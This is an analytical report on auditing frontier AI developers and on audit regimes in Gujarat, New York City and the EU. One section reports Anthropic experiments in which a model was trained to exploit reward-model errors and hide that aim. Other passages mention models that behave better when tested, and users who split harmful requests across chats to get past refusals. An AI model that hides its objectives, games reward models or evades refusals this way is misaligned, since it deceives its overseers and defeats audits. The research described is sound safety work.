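Auditors can be right about the product they examined and still leave readers with a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues give several ways this can happen. A developer usually has many models, and the auditor may examine only the best-known one. The company's flagship chatbot might have strong safeguards while an internal tool has weaker ones and wider permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, so an audit of only its public products would not have covered them.

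Audit results can also go out of date without any change to the model. Suppose an auditor tests a model that can only write text, and the developer later allows it to send emails. A mistake that used to produce a bad paragraph can now send a customer's details to a stranger. Relaxing a filter can have a similar effect.

Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A chatbot that refuses to help someone break into a company's network may still help with every step if the person splits the job into innocent-looking requests and makes each one in a separate chat. An agent that carries out a long series of steps with other software can cause the same problem, and an auditor who tested each step separately would find nothing wrong. Conversely, good monitoring can keep the risk low even when the model itself is risky.

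Security is another reason to look beyond the product. A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, however well those filters performed in the audit. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. But a conclusion about a whole company is harder to state precisely, and harder for others to check, than one about a single model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop a standard way to combine the separate findings.

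### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor gives a model 300 test requests and it handles all of them safely. The model might still fail sometimes, and the auditor can calculate how often. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The auditor can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. A model with that failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

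Even a low failure rate may not be reassuring for a popular service. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so one failure per million messages would have meant 18,000 failures a week. A service that gains users can stay equally reliable for each of them at the same failure rate, but keeping the total number of failures constant requires a lower rate. The number of tests needed to confirm that lower rate rises in proportion to usage.

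Somebody also has to judge whether each response was safe. At one minute per response, three million responses would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. In practice an AI model would do most of the grading, and its mistakes weaken the result. If it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the auditor needs six million trials to reach the same guarantee.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are hard to satisfy. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rephrases each one ten times, the 300 results are not independent, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely. Auditors also learn little from ordinary questions about how the model will respond to attackers, who may try thousands of wordings until one works and then share it online. The results are also misleading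 if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to interpret when the model succeeds. If it writes a working cyberattack, the auditor knows that it can, but if it fails, the auditor may not have found the right way to ask. An AAL-1 auditor who finds no sign of such an ability after three weeks has some evidence that the model lacks it, but cannot rule out that a more skilful team would have found it.

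### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors can get around some of these limits if they can study how a developer trained a model and what happens inside it. To test how much this helps, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an experiment at Anthropic in which they gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

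The aim concerned reward models, which developers use in training to score a language model's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and to avoid revealing its aim. The model also began to exploit mistakes that appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, beyond the habits that the researchers had rewarded.

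Four teams who did not know about the aim had up to three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke the model into revealing the aim, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can sometimes interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and no training data, and did not find the aim.

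This was one failure on one model, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The other teams may have had an easier job than real auditors, because the training data contained documents about the mistakes the model was exploiting. In a follow-up, the researchers, who by then knew the answer, got revealing responses without looking inside the model. They had it write the user's side of a conversation, where it concealed less. Ordinary chat products do not allow this, so even black-box auditors benefit from more control than a customer has.

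Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic later tried to automate the search. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), they gave an AI agent the same problem, and it found the hidden aim in 13 percent of its attempts. When they combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Automation could make audits cheaper, but an auditor who ran this agent once and found nothing would have learned very little.

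*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for deeper access. Its 56 models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator did best on these models with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator, apparently because it could not use their output well. Black-box access can therefore be enough to find a problem, but it is a much poorer basis for concluding that a model has none.

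### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, with varying access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR said at the time that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review, a limitation consistent with the description of AAL-1.

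METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why auditors need evidence beyond what a company puts in its own report. METR wrote that if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR examined two parts of Anthropic's August report separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments, but its conclusions stayed the same.

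For the section on automated research, METR had much more to work with. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It also saw training records, forecasts and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

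The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its members did not all agree, and the team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or three times the earlier one. METR thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration in August, when it publicly claimed a speed-up of less than two times. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

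The public can check only part of METR's estimate. Its published analysis found that scores on a combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

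The assessment resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length, interviews and use of internal records. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not run its own tests on them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the assessment it cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split, which outsiders still cannot verify.

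Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. If METR keeps this access for years, it could do some of the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires, but it would still lack the authority to demand to see whatever it wanted.

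### The White House accord

Five other companies may soon have to arrange something similar. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

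The list of deadlines doesn't specify which models the auditor should examine, what access it should have, whether it must publish its findings or when it must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to test one released model for a few weeks with black-box access, or by giving a team unrestricted access to the company for several years. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so if a company hires its auditor on 31 December, its board committee will probably meet before the auditor has much to report.

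A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). This may change, because Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the commitments into binding rules. For now, the accord creates demand for auditors but doesn't specify what they should do.

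### Cost, secrecy and false comfort

Price is probably the weakest objection to auditing frontier developers. A moderate audit might cost $1 million, about a tenth of what IBM spent on Granite 3 8B, an inexpensive model. The effect on competition is a stronger objection. If audits are voluntary, a careful company spends money and staff time on them, while a careless rival can make similar safety claims without doing so. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want nearly all frontier developers to take part.

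Developers also worry that audits will leak their secrets. Auditors can work on the company's premises and computers, and only some of them need to see the most sensitive material. Companies already make such arrangements when they show confidential files to a possible buyer. These arrangements make the auditor less likely to leak secrets, but they don't help readers check the auditor's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thought getting the report was worth accepting them. He suggested that Congress demand to see the full version. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a public body could see information that would help a competitor if it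 were published. At AAL-3, an oversight body would routinely receive the unredacted reports.

There may not be enough qualified people for all this work, and many of those who are qualified know the people they would be auditing. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of them. An accountant would normally not be allowed to audit someone they had lived with or dated.

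Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence against the harshest version of this objection. Yet METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is the kind of pressure Gyges has in mind.

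Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, making people wait before they move between auditors and developers, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists for particular tasks. These measures should help with conflicts of interest, but the waiting periods would worsen the shortage of experts at first.

Even a well-staffed and independent auditor could falsely reassure the public. Cotra (2026), a METR employee giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when the science is so young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety procedure without anyone knowing whether the procedure works.

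Assurance levels partly address this by requiring the auditor to state what the audit could not have detected. Readers may ignore the warning, though. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. A limited audit of an AI developer can still settle some factual questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it described and released the model it tested. Cotra also sees a useful role for outside evaluators, but wants companies to publish more of their evidence, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgements they cannot examine.

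## Audits required by law and who pays the auditor

METR took no payment for its reviews of Anthropic, but most auditors need paying clients. Usually the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a problem risks losing the next contract. A good reputation can be worth more to an auditor than one client's fees, as DeAngelo argued, but Arthur Andersen's reputation did not prevent its failures at Enron. Making audits compulsory does not remove this conflict of interest and may make it worse, because a company that orders an audit only because the law requires it has little reason to pay extra for a thorough one.

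### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant chooses and pays the auditor. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where plants with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants in the study hired private audit firms. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and were supposed to measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases.

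The formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

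The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to file this kind of audit. The researchers picked about half at random for a new arrangement and left the rest, the control group, under the old one. Under the new arrangement, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor that the plant could not replace. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not where it would happen.

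In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Only 56 percent of the rechecked readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85 percent as compliant, so 29 percent of the readings were falsely reported as compliant. The auditors' figures for dust from boiler chimneys were especially suspicious. They placed 73 percent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading passes without looking implausibly low, but only 19 percent were in that range when rechecked.

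Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings. Some firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still placed too many dust readings just below the limit.

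Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. When researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audit visits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in these plants than in the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator never punished anyone.

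Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they could not tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers, even if rechecks sometimes caught them. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the samples. They also found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy payments helped independently.

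The scheme would be harder to run for AI. Two competent teams that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's tests on the same version of a model, but it couldn't recheck in the same way a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Random assignment also works best with many auditors. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a few organisations can assess frontier models.

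The reform also did not get more plants to file audits. In both groups, about three plants in ten failed to file in a typical year, usually claiming that the requirement did not cover them.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

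The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket from the earlier example, and its software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The supermarket just passes this test. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this particular law.

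Now suppose ten more women applied without stating their sex, and the software rejected them all. The auditor has to report that ten applicants were left out of the calculation, but the published ratio is still 0.8. The women's true selection rate is 40 out of 110, or about 0.36, so the true impact ratio is 0.73.

An auditor who does not know who the ten applicants were can at least calculate a range. If *s* of *n* known women advanced, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate lies between

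*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the women's impact ratio is between 0.73 and 0.91. The lower figure assumes that all the unidentified applicants were women whom the software rejected, and the higher one assumes that they were all women whom it advanced.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to real audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but where the audits disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely to hold for every group. When the researchers assumed that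 the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as the identified ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Even with complete data, an audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose the supermarket has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and equal numbers of each score above the median, but it interviews only the ten highest scorers, nine of whom are men. The audit would show a perfect impact ratio of 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.11.

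The audit data may also have little to do with the employer. The law allows auditors to pool data from several companies that use the same software, and an employer can sometimes publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Because the software did not produce those scores, they cannot show how it treats women.

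One auditor's reports stated that tools had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. The tools may have deserved to pass, but one would also expect to find no failures when employers choose the auditor and might not publish a bad result.

### Why a missing audit proves little

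For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city at the time, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, and the students found 14 reports among those, or about 5 percent. The study is now dated, but the longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

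The employers without audits may still have complied with the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two supermarkets could rent the same software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how its recruiters use the score.

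Other possible innocent explanations are that the employer uses no such software, is still looking for an auditor, or put the report on a page that the students did not find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that have published an audit but cannot tell how many of the others should have.

The published audits may not be typical either. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that continues all year. An employer whose audit shows a low impact ratio might prefer to risk that fine, because publishing the audit could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. This would help explain why nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found had ratios above 0.8. Nobody can therefore tell from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination.

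The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department's work over the law's first two years. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

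The department had no fees to lose, so a conflict of interest cannot explain why it missed so much. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedures, noting that staff had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing companies and asking them to demonstrate their software where appropriate.

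### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is clearer about who it covers. The European Commission publishes a list of the very large platforms and search engines that need a yearly audit under Article 37, so anyone can see when an audit is missing. Temu, a shopping platform that the Commission added in May 2024, had not published an audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

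The audits cover far more than New York's. Auditors must assess how a platform handles reports of illegal content, whether its transparency reports are accurate, and how it identifies and reduces the risks it creates for society. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services in the previous 12 months, cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

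The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which had also produced a fifth of the New York reports, audited Wikipedia. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

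Zornetta found that auditors made substantive remarks or noted exceptions about their clients in every report except Wikipedia's. Deloitte found that Booking.com fully complied with only 33 of 80 applicable requirements and breached 17, and it could not reach a conclusion on the other 30. About a third of the services fell short even on basic transparency reporting. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these faults because they cannot compare a platform's published figures with its internal data.

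KPMG compared the first two rounds of audits. The share of positive opinions on individual requirements rose from 72 to 79 percent, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. Yet 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion, because a service can meet most of its obligations and still fail the audit. KPMG audits some of these services, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the services and how much from changes in the auditors' methods.

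Wikipedia's results show how unstable audit opinions can be. It received no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second, although Albert reports that only AliExpress and X had changed auditors. Wikipedia's compliance may have worsened, or its auditor may have become stricter or interpreted the rules differently.

### What the auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found them unambitious. The auditors often avoided saying what the law required. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations, so it used Meta's own definitions where they existed. Facebook, for example, took "timely" handling of certain complaints to mean within 72 hours, and counted users as posting illegal content "frequently" only after seven violations in a year. EY could check whether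 Facebook met these standards, but did not say whether they were good enough.

Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. The Act requires very large platforms to offer a recommendation option not based on a profile of the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting on after users chose it. Anyone with an account could have checked, but EY's reports did not mention the problem. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. This was a large omission because those algorithms determine much of what users see.

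On risks to society, the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had followed a procedure and kept the paperwork. EY examined how YouTube scored each risk, but does not appear to have judged for itself whether YouTube had found the right risks.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms' compliance with the rules for labelling influencers' advertising. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they appeared to understand the obligation differently and examined it with varying rigour.

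The auditors had some reasonable excuses. The law was new, and the Commission had not explained what many of the obligations meant in practice. The rules also required "reasonable assurance", which means auditors must confirm that something is correct. Under the lower standard of "limited assurance", they need only report that they found nothing wrong. Few auditors had ever given reasonable assurance about matters as vague as a platform's effect on public debate.

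### X changes its auditor

The accounting firms also gave no opinion on many matters that the Commission was already investigating. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit opinion for this reason. The firms' industry group had advised this, arguing that the Commission might have evidence that the auditors had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act to support these omissions, and points out that regulators are likely to be investigating the most important problems. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

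FTI ignored the industry group's advice when it audited X. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. For instance, X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but could not produce it. However, FTI wrongly accepted that X gave outside researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite view in preliminary charges.

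X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on societal risks, partly because the Commission was still investigating. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on matters under investigation. FTI had found nine breaches of individual requirements, and BDO found none. X may have fixed some of the problems, but the reports can't be compared because BDO gave no conclusions on the most contentious ones.

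X was entitled to replace FTI after an unfavourable report, and may have had other reasons for doing so. But any auditor can see that the firm that broke with its peers lost its client after one round. Random assignment removed this risk in Gujarat, where a plant could not dismiss an auditor for reporting too much pollution.

These audits will soon cover an AI product. The Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services listed earlier published their first audits the year after they were listed, so ChatGPT's should appear in 2027. The latest reports are still so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir built a searchable library that lets an AI assistant find passages in them (2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The library makes the reports easier to use, but it can't make up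 for tests the auditors didn't run.

### Who could choose and pay instead

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The audited company | New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act | The auditor may lose the client by reporting a problem |
| An outside body, at random | A central fund | The Gujarat experiment | Needs enough competent auditors and steady funding |
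| People who use the results | The same people | Credit ratings that investors buy | People with little money, such as job applicants, cannot buy an audit |
| The auditor and company, by agreement | The auditor bears its own costs | METR's reviews of Anthropic | The company can withdraw access |

Credit ratings offer some evidence on whether the company or the user should pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which suggests that the source of the money affected its judgement.

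Investors can afford to pay because a better rating helps them make money. The supermarket's applicants would benefit from an honest audit too, but each has too little at stake to commission one. A pooled fund would suit them better. The city could collect a fee from every employer that uses hiring software, choose the auditors and pay them at a fixed rate. It would first have to know which employers use the software, so the law would need a clearer rule about whom it covers, based on what the software does.

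In Gujarat, the auditors' pay came from funds raised for the study, but a permanent scheme would need a levy or public money. Auditing frontier AI need not be expensive. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderate audit, auditing each of the six companies that signed the White House accord might cost $6 million a year or more. Under the accord, the companies will instead hire their own auditors.

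Assigning auditors would be harder than paying them. If only five teams can do the work and two of them have staff who recently worked for the developer, a regulator has three to choose from. The regulator could still choose the auditor and set a fixed term, so that the developer could not dismiss the auditor after a bad report. Pooled payment would be much weaker if the developer chose the auditor, because the auditor would depend on the developer to be hired again.

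Cooling-off periods and rotation are easier to introduce, but probably weaker. A cooling-off period stops an accounting firm from selling consulting to a platform one month and auditing it the next. Rotation keeps an auditor and a company from becoming too close over many years. But auditors in Gujarat had to rotate after three years, and they still falsely reported 29 percent of readings under the old arrangement. An auditor who must leave one client needs to attract another, and the next client may prefer a lenient auditor.

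Rotation can also give a company an excuse to replace a critical auditor. A regulator could reduce this risk by scheduling auditor changes in advance and asking both the company and the auditor to explain any change made ahead of schedule. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation when Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

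### Supervising and licensing auditors

Congress chose to supervise auditors instead. The PCAOB can inspect audit firms' work, investigate the firms and fine them. Its inspections resemble the rechecks in Gujarat because someone the client did not hire examines the work again. They have uncovered many problems, even at the Big Four, that investors could not have seen.

Less evidence exists on whether inspections improve audits. The Big Four's sharp improvement in the latest round may reflect better auditing or more lenient inspectors. The PCAOB's figures also don't show how common poor audits are overall, because it selects many of the audits it inspects for their risk. The rechecks in Gujarat avoided this problem in the reformed group because the researchers selected readings at random. A supervisor of AI auditors could inspect both the riskiest audits, to find serious failures, and a random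 sample, to measure how common failures are.

Such a supervisor would need the power to see what the auditor saw. If METR bases a conclusion on evidence that Anthropic has redacted, another team can check that conclusion only by reading the same evidence and testing the same version of the model. Developers would therefore have to keep old versions and records, and show their secrets to more outsiders. The supervisor would also need technical staff, since New York's experience shows that a public agency can miss most of the problems in front of it.

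Licensing would let a supervisor decide who may work as an auditor and exclude those who do the job badly. In 2026, licensing became part of a dispute over AI legislation in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that a draft Anthropic had been circulating there would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

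Without licensing, a developer could hire a friendly firm with little expertise and call the result an independent evaluation. Licensing would also give auditors something to lose besides their fees. Anthropic's preference for unlicensed evaluators deserves some suspicion because it would be one of the companies being evaluated.

Capable evaluators are scarce, and a demanding licence for auditors could exclude small specialist groups while large accounting firms hire enough staff to qualify. The Digital Services Act's requirements for expertise and independence reduced the number of eligible auditors in Europe, and three accounting firms did nearly all the first audits. A licence could also make weak methods look official before researchers have agreed on how to test for the most serious risks.

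Much would depend on how the licensing body used its powers. Gujarat's regulator already certified auditors and could strike them off, but it did little to check their work. Congress could start with provisional licences for particular kinds of test, so that small groups could qualify for the work they do best. It could also pay for random rechecks from the beginning, to give the licensing body evidence for deciding which licences to renew.

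## Explanations, appeals and human review

Auditors examine many decisions together, so hiring software can pass an audit and still be wrong about a particular applicant. Contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, helps correct individual mistakes. It can also expose faults that auditors miss, because applicants often know facts about themselves that are missing from the software's data.

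### Following one appeal

Suppose the supermarket's software gives an applicant 57 points and rejects her because the threshold is 60. The software had searched a register of forklift licences and didn't find hers, because she got it under her maiden name. If it had found the licence, she would have scored 64.

To challenge this, she has to know that software was involved. If the supermarket writes only that other candidates were stronger, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. She then needs an explanation she can use. If the supermarket tells her that the software found no forklift licence, she can send a copy. A general account of how the software weighs qualifications wouldn't help her much.

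Someone has to receive the copy and be able to act on it. A reviewer who sees only the score of 57 cannot find the mistake, which is one reason the supermarket needs a log of the register search. The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the rejection, and a deadline, because a correct answer is no use to the applicant after the supermarket has filled the job.

Even if she gets an interview, the software will keep rejecting other people whose licences are in a former name, many of them women. Unless the supermarket fixes the fault and checks its past decisions for it, each of these applicants will have to discover it alone.

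Losses at each step compound. If notice, explanation, access to an appeal, competent review and a timely answer each worked for 80 percent of the people who reached that step, only about a third of wrongly rejected applicants would succeed (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

### Rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers some of these steps. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

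The supermarket might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, also reads the article broadly. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), it accepts that even a platform's choice of which posts to show someone might count as a decision, especially when the consequences are serious.

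The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not explaining the assessment, but the court enforcing that ruling did not know what a sufficient explanation would contain.

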